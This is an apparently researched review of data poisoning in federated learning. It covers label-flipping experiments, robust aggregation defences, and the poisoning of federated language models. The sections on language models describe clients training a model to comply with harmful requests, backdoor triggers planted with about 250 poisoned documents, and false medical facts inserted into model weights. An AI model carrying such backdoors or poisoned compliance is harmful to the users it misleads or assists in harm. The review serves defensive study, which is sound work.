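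FLTrust also worked well against label flipping. When three malicious clients held 64% of the circles, it reduced the share of circles mistaken for donuts from 12.6% to 0.8%, about the same as without an attack. Malicious clients had average trust scores of 0.16 to 0.29 and honest ones 0.38 to 0.43, but every client kept some influence in every round.

The one-half threshold may explain why this was enough. FLTrust cut the three clients' share of the total weight from 34.3% to 19.0%. If the influence of their circles shrank in proportion, the relabelled share fell from 64% to about 45%, just below one half. This calculation is rough, because FLTrust also makes all updates equally long. Perifanis and Pavlidis think the equal lengths helped against the backdoor, whose success fell by more than the attackers' weight did.

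The test conditions favoured the defence. The clean sketches came from the same source as the test sketches, whereas a hospital's reference set might not represent other hospitals' patients. Attackers who know which defence a server uses can often tailor their updates to evade it, so tests against fixed attacks tend to overstate how well a defence works. Each setting was run only once. FLTrust gave almost no protection when all ten clients were malicious, even though the server's own examples were clean, because it can only choose among the updates that clients send.

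### One network out of three

In *BRFID*, Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026) simulated three clients, one of them malicious, training a system to distinguish attacks on computer networks from harmless traffic. Each client trained 100 decision trees, which classify an example through a series of yes-or-no questions. The server pooled all 300 trees and had them vote, rather than averaging parameters.

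One client reversed some of its labels at random. The table shows percentage accuracy on a shared test set.

| Labels reversed at the malicious client | All 300 trees | The malicious client's 100 trees |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96 | 99.96 |
| 20% | 99.94 | 99.82 |
| 40% | 99.94 | 97.65 |
| 60% | 99.96 | 84.33 |

The attacker ruined his own trees but barely changed the shared model. Even if all 100 of his trees vote for the wrong answer, the majority is wrong only when at least 51 of the 200 honest trees are also wrong. That rarely happens on a dataset this easy. It would happen more often with unfamiliar types of attack, on which the honest trees disagree.

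The accuracy of 84.33% is odd because a client that reverses 60% of its labels at random has more wrong labels than right ones, so its trees should misclassify most examples. The figure would make more sense if the client had relabelled only attacks as harmless. Attacks make up about a fifth of the dataset, so trees that classified everything as harmless would still be about 80% accurate.

Muallem and colleagues propose that a server could find a malicious client by testing each client's trees separately. The server would need correctly labelled test data and access to individual clients' models. The test would also miss mild poisoning, since reversing 20% of the labels lowered the malicious client's accuracy by only 0.14 points.

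They warn that one such client could seriously damage a system that averages parameters, but they didn't test this. A large update can dominate an average, whereas a tree has only one vote however wrong it is. They also ran their experiment only once and measured overall accuracy, which doesn't show whether the shared model became worse at recognising one type of attack.

### Can one client spoil the model?

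Wei and colleagues warn that data from "even a single client" can damage the whole model. Evidence now shows more precisely how much damage to expect, at least from a client that trains normally on false labels.

Suppose N clients have equal amounts of data and the same mix of classes, and one of them relabels its whole source class. Then 1/N of that class's labels are false. With two or more clients, this share cannot exceed the one-half threshold for clear examples. With 50 clients, it is 2%, enough to change the prediction only for pictures that are almost evenly balanced between two classes.

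The experiments with a single malicious client mostly fit this picture:

| Experiment | The client's weight | Its share of the attacked class | Effect on the shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muallem and colleagues, network traffic | 100 of 300 votes | Labels reversed in both classes | Overall accuracy down by at most 0.02 points |
| Perifanis and Pavlidis, sketches | 9.8% | 2.2% | None measurable |
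| Fung and colleagues, digits | 1 of 11 clients | About half | 35.9% of 1s mistaken for 7s |
| Tolpegin and colleagues, photographs and clothes | 1 of 50 clients | About 2% | Recall for the class down by 0 to 1.4 points |
| *Back to the Drawing Board*, CIFAR-10 | 1 of 1,000 clients | All classes attacked, with up to 50,000 false examples | Overall accuracy down by 1.5 points |

Damage depends more on a malicious client's share of the attacked class than on its share of the federation. Fung and colleagues' attacker was one of 11 clients but had half the influence on the digit 1. In Peng and colleagues' tests with ten clients, a single poisoned client could lower performance under plain averaging by about 10 points when the clients had very different data. But controlling a third of the votes had no effect in the intrusion-detection test, where the honest clients also had plenty of examples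 of both classes.

Having many participants does not protect a federated model if the data are concentrated in a few of them. Among 100 hospitals, for example, a specialist centre that treats most patients with a rare disease can outweigh the other 99 on that disease if it consistently uses the wrong diagnosis code.

A client can also hold a large share of the data in every class. One centre in Malkani's skin-image data held more than half of the images, so a labelling habit at that centre could become the federation's standard. In large phone systems, by contrast, each phone has a tiny weight and may take part in only a few rounds, so false labels on a single phone should have no noticeable effect unless they concern something that hardly anyone else's data contain.

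Backdoors could be an exception, because honest clients have no examples with the trigger to offset the false ones. But in Perifanis and Pavlidis' test, a single malicious client raised the backdoor's success rate only from 0.4% to 0.7%, or about 14 more sketches out of 4,500. A network that trained all its layers might have learned the trigger more easily.

The warning is much more accurate for a client that alters its update. If the server takes a plain average of the updates and doesn't limit their length, one such client can wreck the model in the first round it joins, however large the federation is. It can also target specific inputs. *Back to the Drawing Board* cites an attack in which a single client made a model misclassify one chosen example every time. Limiting the length of updates prevents a client from wrecking the whole model this way, but Lycklama and colleagues found that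 attackers can still cause errors on rare inputs.

### Evidence from working systems

All the measurements above come from simulations, not from attacks or labelling accidents in federations that people were relying on, so they cannot show how often either happens. Companies don't publish the data from their own federations, so *Back to the Drawing Board* used public datasets, as most research does.

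Perifanis and Pavlidis came somewhat closer to real use with a live session at a summer school, where participants were meant to draw sketches on their own devices, train a shared model and then try to poison it. They report no measurements from the session because they could not control how many people took part or what each person drew.

A lack of reported incidents would be weak evidence that systems are safe. *Back to the Drawing Board* describes a company whose model could reach 85% accuracy but reaches only 78% to 82% because of an attack. With no reliable benchmark for its task, the company would assume this was the best possible result. An honest labelling error could go unnoticed in the same way. So could a model's failure on a single class, unless someone tests that class separately.

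## False statements in the training of language models

When a federation trains a language model, the false data are sentences, so "misinformation" has its everyday meaning. For example, a client's training text might falsely claim that a vaccine causes a disease.

A large language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Developers pretrain it on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set, such as questions with good answers. The federations in this section start from a pretrained model and only fine-tune it.

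### A small set of added weights

Sending billions of parameters in every round would be slow, so these federations mostly use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes a large table of parameters, W, and trains two thin tables, A and B, whose product changes the model:

W′ = W + A · B

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, A has 8 columns and B has 8 rows, then A and B together contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained only 3.4 million added weights in a model with 8 billion parameters.

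Each client trains A and B on its own question-and-answer pairs, and the server averages the results. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* that most such systems average A and B separately. This differs slightly from averaging the clients' models. If A and B are both 1 at one client and both 3 at another, the products are 1 and 9, with a mean of 5, but the separate averages give 2 × 2 = 4. A server that inspects only A and B also never checks their product, which is what changes the model.

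### One wrong word among many right ones

For a question q and an answer with tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, training minimises:

L(a | q) = −Σⱼ ln p(aⱼ | q, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁)

The training loss of a language model is the cross-entropy loss of a classifier, summed over the tokens of the answer. Each token is a label, so a false answer of 20 tokens may have only one wrong label. "Adults should take 500 mg a day" is a fluent answer to a question about dosage, even if the right dose is 50 mg.

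When one wrong number makes an answer false, the error is hard to detect from the answer's loss. Suppose a false answer has 20 tokens, and a model gives the wrong number a probability of 0.01 and each of the other 19 tokens a probability of 0.9. The average loss per token is 0.33. A correct answer in unusual wording, with a probability of 0.5 for each token, has an average loss of 0.69, so small-loss selection would discard it before the false answer.

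Testing the finished model is also harder, because a server can measure recall for each of ten classes but can't ask a language model about every fact. The one-half threshold also offers less protection, because language models often choose words at random according to the probabilities they assign. If a tenth of the training answers to a question are false, an ideal model that samples this way will give the false answer about one time in ten, much like the image generators trained on flipped labels.

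Du, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *FedDQC*, let clients screen their own examples with a score that measures how much the question helps the model predict the answer:

score = L(a) − L(a | q)

L(a) is the model's loss on the answer without the question, and the score is how much that loss falls when the model also gets the question. If the loss falls from 60 to 35, the score is 25. If it falls only to 58, the score is 2, and the answer probably belongs to some other question. Clients discard low-scoring examples and train on the highest-scoring ones first, then score the rest again as the model improves.

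Du and colleagues made half of the training data low-quality. Accuracy on medical research questions fell from 75.0% to 68.1%, and their method brought it back to 75.1%. On maths problems, accuracy fell from 29.9% to 20.5% and recovered to 29.0%. Scoring took about 1% of the training time.

The score measures how well an answer fits its question, and "500 mg" fits a question about dosage as well as "50 mg" does. The score could drop for the wrong dose if the model learned the right one in pretraining, but it would then also drop for a correct new finding that contradicts what the model learned.

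### Clients that teach a model to comply

An accurate answer can also be harmful, as when a model explains how to commit a crime. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) tested what happens if some clients train on harmful requests paired with answers that comply.

Ten clients, three of them malicious, fine-tuned Llama2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Each client had 500 examples, and three of the ten took part in each of the 100 training rounds. The honest clients' examples were real chatbot conversations from either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. The malicious clients' examples came from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, or from another language model.

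The table shows the percentage of responses to harmful requests that a language model judged safe. "Best older defence" is the highest score among six methods, including Krum, the median and FoolsGold. "Repair" is further training by the server on examples from a separate language model.

| Honest data | Malicious data | No attack | Attack | Best older defence | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
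| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 66.2 | 26.0 | 27.9 | 84.2 |
| LMSYS-Chat | Generated | 66.2 | 11.4 | 16.7 | 83.1 |
| WildChat | BeaverTails | 43.3 | 12.3 | 14.0 | 82.1 |
| WildChat | Generated | 43.3 | 5.8 | 10.2 | 72.5 |

With LMSYS-Chat, the attack barely changed the model's helpfulness score on ordinary questions (4.19 without an attack, 4.14 or 4.19 with one), so a test of general ability would not have detected the damage. With WildChat, the score fell a little, from 4.75 to 4.54 or 4.40.

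According to the abstract, the older defences gained at most 4 points, but the full results include gains of 5.4 points on this measure and 15 points on a cruder measure that searches responses for set phrases. Still, none of the older defences came close to restoring the model's safety.

Ye and colleagues argue that honest and malicious clients train the model to do nearly the same thing, which is to answer a request in detail. The two groups' updates did not form separate clusters, and Krum gave two honest clients a weight of zero.

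The test conditions probably also contributed. With three of ten clients malicious and three drawn per round, attackers have a majority in about 18% of rounds. Three updates per round are too few for Krum's guarantee. Honest conversations may also contain few harmful requests. If 2% of the honest examples were refusals, there would be 70 of them, against the attackers' 1,500 examples of compliance. The attackers, though a minority of the clients, would then supply the vast majority of the examples showing how to respond to harmful requests.

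To repair the finished model, the server trained it for 500 steps on 1,000 examples of refusals and ordinary helpful answers. The method is compatible with secure aggregation. It works because the server can respond correctly to almost any harmful request by refusing. To repair a false belief about a drug, the server would have to know that the belief exists and what the correct answer is.

The repair also gives the server a lot of power. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) studies the opposite case, in which a dishonest server uses its own training step to plant a backdoor in a question-answering model.

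### Recognising harmful updates

Tao and colleagues repeated the attack with two newer models, again with ten clients, three of which took part in each round. With Llama 3.1 8B and the LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails datasets, the share of safe responses fell from 75.8% to 20.8% when two clients were malicious, and to 7.7% when five were.

Unlike Ye and colleagues, they found that malicious updates could be told apart from honest ones. Their defence works as follows:

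1. Before the federation starts, the server trains a simple classifier on example updates that it knows to be honest or malicious. The classifier looks only at the changes to B in the model's first layer.
2. During training, each client also trains a second adapter, which starts from a fixed point and never enters the shared model.
3. The classifier checks this second adapter after each of the client's ten training steps.
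4. If it flags a share ρ of the steps, the server multiplies the client's usual weight by (1 − ρ)⁷.

With three malicious clients, this raised the share of safe responses from 14.8% to 77.1%, while Multi-Krum reached only 20.6%. The two studies' findings are compatible because Ye and colleagues compared the updates with one another, whereas Tao and colleagues had labelled examples of what to look for.

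The penalty cuts an honest client's weight by more than half if one step in ten is flagged (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). The classifier also needs retraining for each new model, and its examples have to start from the same random numbers as the clients' adapters. A client that controls its own software could train the second adapter on harmless text. A classifier that recognises compliance with harmful requests may well miss a false dose, because an update from a false medical answer should look much like one from a true answer.

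### Measuring factual errors

Few studies of federated language models count false statements. Dong and colleagues report that malicious clients increased LLaMA-7B's factual errors by 833% while its text stayed fluent. But the clients altered their updates directly, so the result does not show what ordinary training on false sentences would do.

*SafeLM* (2026) reports that its federated system reduced the share of unsupported claims in news summaries from 34.7% to 20.5%. Letting the model look up documents reduced the share to 21.3% on its own, so most of the gain doesn't require the rest of the system. *SafeLM* tests poisoning and factual accuracy separately, so it doesn't show how many false claims malicious clients would cause.

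There is indirect evidence that false medical claims could spread through a federation. In *Flow of Knowledge* (2025), fine-tuning a small model on one client's English medical exam questions raised its accuracy on Chinese questions by 5.2 points and on Indian ones by 3.8. The study did not test whether false claims transfer in the same way.

A small part of a model can also hold many false facts. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how researchers changed 1.1% of a model's weights to insert incorrect biomedical facts. They tested this on a set of 1,025 such facts, and the model's performance on other biomedical tasks stayed about the same. They edited the weights directly, without federated learning, and the share they changed is about 25 times the share that Tao and colleagues trained.

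### False medical text in central training

Much of the concern about false text comes from central training, where one organisation holds all the data. For example, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular pretraining dataset. Their study appeared in *Nature Medicine*, and the US health agency AHRQ summarised it on PSNet in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025).

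According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. If the increase is relative, a model that would have produced 100 harmful passages would produce about 105. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* that the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks.

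The 0.001% figure cannot apply literally to a federation like Ye and colleagues', which has 5,000 examples in total, because 0.001% of that would be a twentieth of one example. The share of false text within a topic is probably more important than its share of the whole dataset. If vaccines took up only 0.01% of the dataset and all the false text was about them, a tenth of the text about vaccines would be false.

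For a similar effect in a federation, one client would have to supply much of the text on a topic, as a hospital might for a rare disease. Its false answers would also have to override what the model learned in pretraining, whereas Alber and colleagues trained their models on true and false text together. Finally, the change would have to survive averaging with updates from clients that never mention the topic, which would dilute the false answers without contradicting them.

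Alber and colleagues also proposed checking a model's output against a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. A federation could do this without seeing anyone's updates. The check would be weakest for new or rare treatments that the database doesn't cover.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied backdoors in centralized training. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the training data contained 250 such documents, but the attack failed with 100.

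The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of their training tokens. The extra clean text did little to weaken the attack, presumably because it never contains the trigger. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

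Averaging alone would not prevent this. If every client takes one gradient step on all its data per round, poisoned documents have the same influence as in centralized training. But if clients take many steps between uploads and a single client holds all 250 documents, the shared model learns from them only in rounds that include this client, and only in proportion to the client's weight.

Souly and colleagues found that attacks needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained many of them. They hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. A hospital that takes part in every round could supply those steps, but a phone that joins once could not. The backdoor would also have to survive honest clients' training between rounds, and in Souly and colleagues' tests, further clean training slowly weakened it.

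The result is therefore most likely to carry over to a few institutions that train together in every round with no limit on their updates. Even there it isn't certain, since one malicious client in ten barely planted a backdoor in Perifanis and Pavlidis' sketch experiment.

### When the label is a judgement about truth

A federated detector of false news is an ordinary classifier trained on news reports labelled true or false. Its clients might be newspapers or fact-checking groups, each with its own collection of labelled reports. Unlike the label on a picture of a dog, the label on a news report depends on the labeller's judgement of the evidence available at the time.

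Clients may not agree on what counts as misinformation. Catuogno, Di Nardo and colleagues note in *On Effective Ways to Warn People Against Misleading Contents* that "fake news" has no agreed definition. They follow a Council of Europe report that distinguishes misinformation (false, but shared without intent to harm) from disinformation (false and deliberate) and malinformation (true, but used to harm). Other authors call any false information misinformation, whatever the intent. If someone leaks a genuine private letter to ruin its author, one client may label the letter true and another misleading, and both can defend their choice.

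A malicious labeller chooses labels to change the model, whereas in an honest disagreement both sides believe their labels. The federation may not be able to tell these apart from the updates, but it could ask clients which sources they relied on, or check whether they correct a label when new evidence appears. A client that marks every story from one newspaper as false deserves suspicion, but it may be sincerely partisan.

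Filtering labels by majority vote works well if the clients are usually right and make their mistakes independently. If each of nine clients is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a claim is so misleading that each client has only a 40% chance of judging it correctly, the majority has about a 27% chance of being right, which is worse than asking one client.

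The independence of news labels is also doubtful. Suppose a local newspaper reports that a town's water is contaminated and has laboratory results to prove it. Eight national newspapers label the report false because they all rely on the same ministry's denial. The federation counts eight votes, but they all rest on one source.

If all nine participants have equal weight, a plain average gives the local newspaper a ninth of the influence. A robust aggregation rule or a trust score based on agreement may exclude the newspaper, just as it might exclude a hospital with rare cases. The detector then also loses the newspaper's correct labels for other stories.

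Catuogno and colleagues describe astroturfing, in which a hidden organiser uses fake profiles to create the appearance of popular support. Such an organiser could also register many labelling clients to create a false majority. FoolsGold might catch these clients, but it could also penalise honest fact-checkers who agree with each other.

The clients could instead keep the disagreement in the training data by using a label for the water report that is eight-ninths "false" and one-ninth "true", so that the detector learns to express some doubt. The federation could also judge clients by their record on claims that later evidence settled, rather than by how often they agree with the others. But preserving minority labels also preserves lies, so if eight honest newspapers label a true report correctly and a ninth lies about it, the detector would learn that the report has a one-in-nine chance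 of being false.

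## What false data do to people's trust and to everyday use

No published study seems to have measured people's trust in a federated model before and after someone poisoned it. Wei and colleagues argue that a federation must keep misinformation out to maintain its model's credibility, but they measured accuracy, not trust. Other researchers have surveyed or interviewed patients, clinicians and organisations about federated learning or medical AI, but without comparing poisoned and unpoisoned models. All of this evidence is indirect, and most of it comes from small groups in health care.

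### Lower trust and better-judged trust

It is sensible to lose trust in a model that has become unreliable. Suppose one hospital's false labels have made a shared model less accurate on images from an old type of scanner. Of 1,000 scans, 100 come from that scanner. The model is correct on 40% of these and 95% of the rest, while a doctor working without it is correct on 85% of both groups.

| How the doctor uses the model | Correct, old scanner (of 100) | Correct, other scanners (of 900) | Total correct |
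|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows it | 40 | 855 | 895 |
| Never follows it | 85 | 765 | 850 |
| Ignores it only for the old scanner | 85 | 855 | 940 |

A doctor who stops using the model gets fewer diagnoses right overall than one who always follows it, but does much better for the old scanner's patients. To get the best result, a doctor has to know where the model fails. A federation that keeps quiet about an incident to preserve trust therefore prevents doctors from using the model well.

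A survey question such as "How much do you trust this model?" cannot show whether doctors who learn of a poisoning become better at judging the model's suggestions or only more suspicious of them. To find out, researchers could show doctors a mixture of right and wrong suggestions, tell half of the doctors about a poisoning, and count how often each group follows each kind. If the informed doctors reject right and wrong suggestions alike, they have only become more suspicious, but if they mainly reject the wrong ones, their judgment has improved.

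### People and institutions that contribute data

A phone owner can see the suggestions an app makes and, with Gboard, can opt out of the training. She can't tell whether her typing changed the model or what other phones contributed, so she has to trust the company's program and strangers' data. If false data make the suggestions worse, she loses a little time. A patient usually sees even less, because the hospital contributes her records and she may never hear of the model.

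In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), Kairouz and colleagues listed as open questions whether the benefits and limits of a federated system could be made intuitive to the average user, and whether such systems might give people a false sense of privacy. People could also have a false sense of accuracy. For example, telling a patient that her records never leave the hospital doesn't tell her whether the other hospitals' records are correct.

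Williams, MacArthur and colleagues (2025), in *New ways to use imaging data in cardiovascular research*, surveyed 67 people involved in heart-imaging research in the UK. Twelve, all at universities, were using federated learning, 21 planned to use it, and 31 did neither. At an online workshop, some participants expected federated learning to reduce the burden of regulation and others expected it to increase the burden. Participants also thought quality control would be harder. The patients and members of the public who took part wanted the complicated terms explained, and stressed that researchers must earn and keep people's trust.

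The November 2021 survey covered whether people used federated learning, not whether false data would put them off. For *Preparing for an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Future*, researchers interviewed 12 patients that same year about AI in health care generally. Trust was also a main theme in those interviews, along with data governance and the validation of AI tools. All 12 patients were 40 or older and ten were women, so their views may not be typical.

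Unlike a patient, a hospital can audit its own labels and test each new global model on its own patients. But it has to trust its partners' labels and the server. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Mohammed, Alhadidi and Ngom, 2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, points out that a dishonest server could change clients' weights, maintain different versions of the model or help a client plant a backdoor. If false data leave the shared model no better than one the hospital could have trained alone, the hospital has wasted the staff time and legal work it put into joining.

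The best evidence about institutions comes from *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025). Between May and September 2025, Kuo, Yadav and Smith interviewed 21 people who work on federations of organisations, for 30 to 60 minutes each. Ten came from companies or groups that supply the software and coordination, seven were researchers, and only four came from organisations that own data. About half worked on systems in production and the rest on prototypes. The interviewers asked about each person's role, how their organisation used or hoped to use federated learning, and what stood in the way.

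All the interviewees said that their projects depend on established relationships and legal contracts. The contracts specify the training procedure, what data each member must supply, who may use the model, and the penalties for breaking the rules. In every working system, one trusted party coordinates the others. One interviewee at a financial organisation said that outside clients wanted to talk only to the coordinator, not to each other.

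Kuo and colleagues note that a contract gives members a legal means of retaliation and enough trust to go ahead, though it adds no defence against an attack. This seems a reasonable way to deter sabotage, but a contract that punishes bad data could work badly for honest mistakes, because a hospital that finds a fault in its own coding table would have less reason to report it.

Trust between institutions also grows from experience. *FedECA* (2023) describes a working federation of three clinical centres that studied treatments for metastatic pancreatic cancer. Its developers say that partners usually come to trust each other through earlier successful projects, and that open-source code helps. Open code lets a hospital check what the training program does, but not whether a partner's diagnoses are correct.

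Data may be unavailable even when people are willing to share them. *Perceptions and knowledge of machine learning for paediatric related decision support* reports a survey of clinicians who lead paediatric emergency care in the UK and Ireland, in which 92.3% saw value in making data available for research. But 27.7% said that only some of their data would be accessible, and another 27.7% either said none would be or were unsure. The questions concerned a shared store of anonymised data, so the figures may be different for a federation, where the data stay at each site.

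False data also affect what members consider fair. Kuo and colleagues' interviewees said the members with the least or poorest data gain most from a shared model, so federations tend to form between organisations of similar size. A hospital that pays two people to read each scan may resent a partner that pays only one, even if nobody has done anything wrong. The interviewees' organisations hardly used the available methods for estimating each member's contribution.

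### People who rely on the output

A doctor can see the model's suggestion and sometimes learn, weeks later, whether it was right. But she has to trust the training data, usually including her own hospital's, without being able to check them. False data harm her patients most, since a missed diagnosis can delay treatment.

A fault in a model is hard to notice from one doctor's experience. Suppose a doctor sees four patients a year with a certain disease, and false labels have reduced the model's recall for that disease from 90% to 50%. The model would still have about a 31% chance of missing at most one of the four. With 90% recall, it would miss at least one about 34% of the time, so a single miss is weak evidence of a fault. The hospitals would have to pool their records of the model's errors to detect the change early.

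People's general opinion of AI does not seem to predict how much they rely on it in a particular case. *Is accuracy enough?*, a 2026 survey on decision support in clinical neurophysiology (tests of the brain, nerves and muscles), found that respondents were positive about AI overall but more cautious about a concrete case in which the system influenced a clinical decision. It concludes that high accuracy alone probably won't overcome scepticism, and that clinicians also need transparency and a better understanding of AI.

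This sample was unusually interested in AI, so other clinicians may be more reserved. Some of that reserve could be useful, because a federated model can have good average accuracy and still fail on one class. Clinicians therefore have good reason to ask how well the model does on their kind of patient.

In *Machine Learning–Based Analysis of Encrypted Medical Data in the Cloud*, a 2021 study, medical, technical and research experts suggest reassuring people about models trained on protected data through clear communication, certification of the privacy technology and education for medical staff. The study calls for research on whether these measures work and on what patients think. Certifying the privacy technology could mislead people if they take the certificate as a guarantee of the model's advice, because encryption protects false records as well as true ones.

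People can also lose trust in a model for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Roszel (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Machine Learning*, notes that diagnostic systems that perform well under controlled conditions often perform badly in real use and slow diagnosis down. If doctors stop using a federated model after an incident, researchers would have to rule out these ordinary problems before blaming the false data.

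### Debugging data that nobody else may see

The people who run a federation can see whether updates arrive, how the global model performs on their own test data and, unless they use secure aggregation, what each update looks like. They have to trust that the clients' labels are right and that clients report any test results honestly, and when the data are false, they mainly lose time.

Kuo and colleagues' interviewees said debugging was particularly hard after deployment because developers have restricted access to other organisations' computers. In federations without a company to provide support, people doubted other sites' results even when no error had appeared. In one interviewee's project, hospital IT departments refused to grant the administrator rights that part of the software needed, and the interviewee expected that researchers would have to visit some hospitals in person.

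*From Pilots to Production* (2026), which draws on experience at American national laboratories, lists reliability failures, governance gaps and a lack of trust among the barriers to any federation across institutions. A poor result could come from a software fault, a mismatch between two hospitals' file formats, a real difference between their patients, or false labels. Kuo and colleagues found that, outside simulations, it is hard even to tell whether differences between clients' data caused a model to perform poorly.

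Some software companies offer a sandbox, an isolated environment where developers test their code on mock data. These tests can reveal that a program reads the wrong column, but not that a hospital's annotators confuse two diseases, because the mock data do not contain the annotators' mistakes.

To find mistakes of that kind, the coordinator can ask each hospital to run checks locally and report only the results. A simple check is to count how often each label occurs by year and by scanner, since a sudden change may point to a new coding table. A second specialist can also relabel a random sample. If 5% of all labels are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰).

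A random sample of 100 records can miss a rare disease entirely, as can FLTrust's small root dataset, so to check for targeted errors the hospital should draw some examples from every class. If someone has relabelled patients with the disease as healthy, the specialist must look for them among the records labelled "healthy", where they may be very rare.

Even a good warning system produces false alarms. Suppose 20 honest hospitals train for 100 rounds, and each has a 1% chance per round of triggering an alarm. The coordinator can expect 20 false alarms. If each takes one person a day to investigate, that is a month of work. Each hospital has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), so a rule that excludes a hospital after one alarm would remove most of the honest ones. In practice, the same few hospitals would probably be flagged repeatedly because their patients are unusual.

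### Explaining an exclusion and hearing an appeal

A client removed from the federation needs an explanation it can use. Telling a hospital that its updates in rounds 40 to 60 made the model less likely to recognise grade 3 disease shows it which records to check, while telling it only that its update was too far from the others does not. But the coordinator can only give the more specific explanation if it can see individual updates and understands which class they affect. A low trust score would not help the hospital find the problem either, because it combines the effects of wrong labels, rare patients and ordinary variation in one number.

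Explaining in more detail why a participant was excluded also carries risks. An attacker who learns which test flagged his updates can adjust the next ones to pass it. A coordinator that shows an excluded hospital how its updates differ from everyone else's may reveal something about the other hospitals' patients. A possible compromise is to let an independent expert see the full comparison and report only the conclusion.

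Kuo and colleagues describe contracts with penalties but no procedure for appealing against an exclusion. An appeal could work like this:

1. The coordinator lowers the client's weight while the case is open but does not expel it.
2. The client and an outside specialist separately relabel a sample from the suspect class. They also check whether the software that exports the records changed recently.
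3. The coordinator trains the model with and without the client for some rounds, and several members test both versions on their own patients, including any who have the rare disease.
4. If the labels hold up, the client gets its weight back and the coordinator adjusts the test that flagged it. If they are wrong, the client corrects them and rejoins.

The third step needs extra training, and the members must agree in advance on what counts as an improvement. But Malkani found that losing the largest of four heart hospitals could lower a model's score by 15 points or more, so a quick appeal may be worth the extra work.

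Phones have no practical equivalent, because the server often can't contact a particular phone and its owner won't relabel a sample of her typing. She may never find out that a program has excluded her updates. The loss to her is probably small unless the exclusion affects a whole group, such as speakers of a minority dialect.

The coordinator can also avoid excluding some clients. Wei and colleagues describe STDLens, a defence that divides updates into two clusters and identifies the poisoned one by how they change over time. When the clusters overlap, it sets aside the uncertain region before removing any clients. A person should examine those borderline cases.

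### Finding and repairing the damage

Mohammed and colleagues argue that a federation can respond properly to a poisoning only if it has independently verifiable evidence of who acted, what changed and when. A single organisation can keep a history of its dataset and training, but a federation has to assemble this evidence from separate owners, some of whom may be at fault.

A repair has five steps:

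1. **Find when the fault began.** The server tests saved versions of the model on the class that has gone wrong. It starts with the middle version, then takes the middle of whichever half contains the drop, and so on. With 3,000 saved versions, this takes about 12 tests. It works if recall fell once and stayed low, but can mislead if recall jumps up and down, as it did in some of Tolpegin and colleagues' runs.
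2. **Identify the client.** The server compares the updates from around that time, and the suspected client checks its labels. If secure aggregation hides the updates, the coordinator can repeat part of the training with half of the clients absent and see whether the fault disappears. To find one faulty client among 16, it has to do this four times, and the absence of honest clients' data may confuse the result.
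3. **Stop the false data.** The client corrects its labels, or the server stops using its updates.
4. **Repair the model.** The server trains it further, returns to an earlier version, or tries to remove the client's influence.
5. **Test, approve and replace.** Members check the repaired model on each class and install it. They also look for people whom the faulty version may have harmed.

The quickest option in step 4 is to continue training without the client and let the effect of its data fade. In Wei and colleagues' simulation, the effects of label flipping lasted 30 to 50 rounds after the attack stopped. The safer option is to go back to a version from before the fault and repeat the training since then. The table gives estimates of how long each option would take if false data entered at round 2,000 in a model like Gboard's Japanese one, which took 38 days to train for 3,000 rounds.

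| Repair | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Continue without the client | 30–50 | 9–15 hours |
| Return to round 2,000 and repeat the rest | 1,000 | 13 days |
| Start again | 3,000 | 38 days |

These are calculations rather than measurements of actual repairs. Nobody has shown that a large language model for phones would forget as quickly as Wei and colleagues' small image classifier did, and backdoors can fade much more slowly. The server can also restore the earlier version only if it kept a copy.

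### Taking one client out of an average

Federated unlearning is the attempt to remove a client's influence without starting again. For a single round it is easy. If w is the average, a is the client's weight and v is the value it sent, the average of the others is:

w′ = (w − a · v) / (1 − a)

In the earlier three-client example, the smallest client had a weight of 0.1 and raised the average from 2.0 to 2.3 by sending 5.0. Subtracting that client's contribution of 0.5 and dividing by the remaining weight of 0.9 gives 2.0 again, the average without the false data.

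After several rounds, subtracting a faulty client's latest update does not remove all of its effect, because the honest clients started from a model that its false data had already changed. Suppose nine honest clients and one faulty client train a parameter that starts at 0. In every round, each client moves the parameter halfway from the global value to its own best value, which is 2 for the honest clients and 5 for the faulty one, and the results are averaged. After two rounds, the global value is 1.725, but without the faulty client it would be 1.5. Removing that client from the second average gives 1.575. The remaining error of 0.075 comes from the first round and is now part of the honest clients' updates.

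Some researchers interviewed by Kuo and colleagues wanted a guarantee that a member can leave a federation and have its influence removed from the shared model. They suggested that members train separate models and merge them only once, so that a departing member's contribution can simply be subtracted. Members would then give up the benefits of training together over many rounds.

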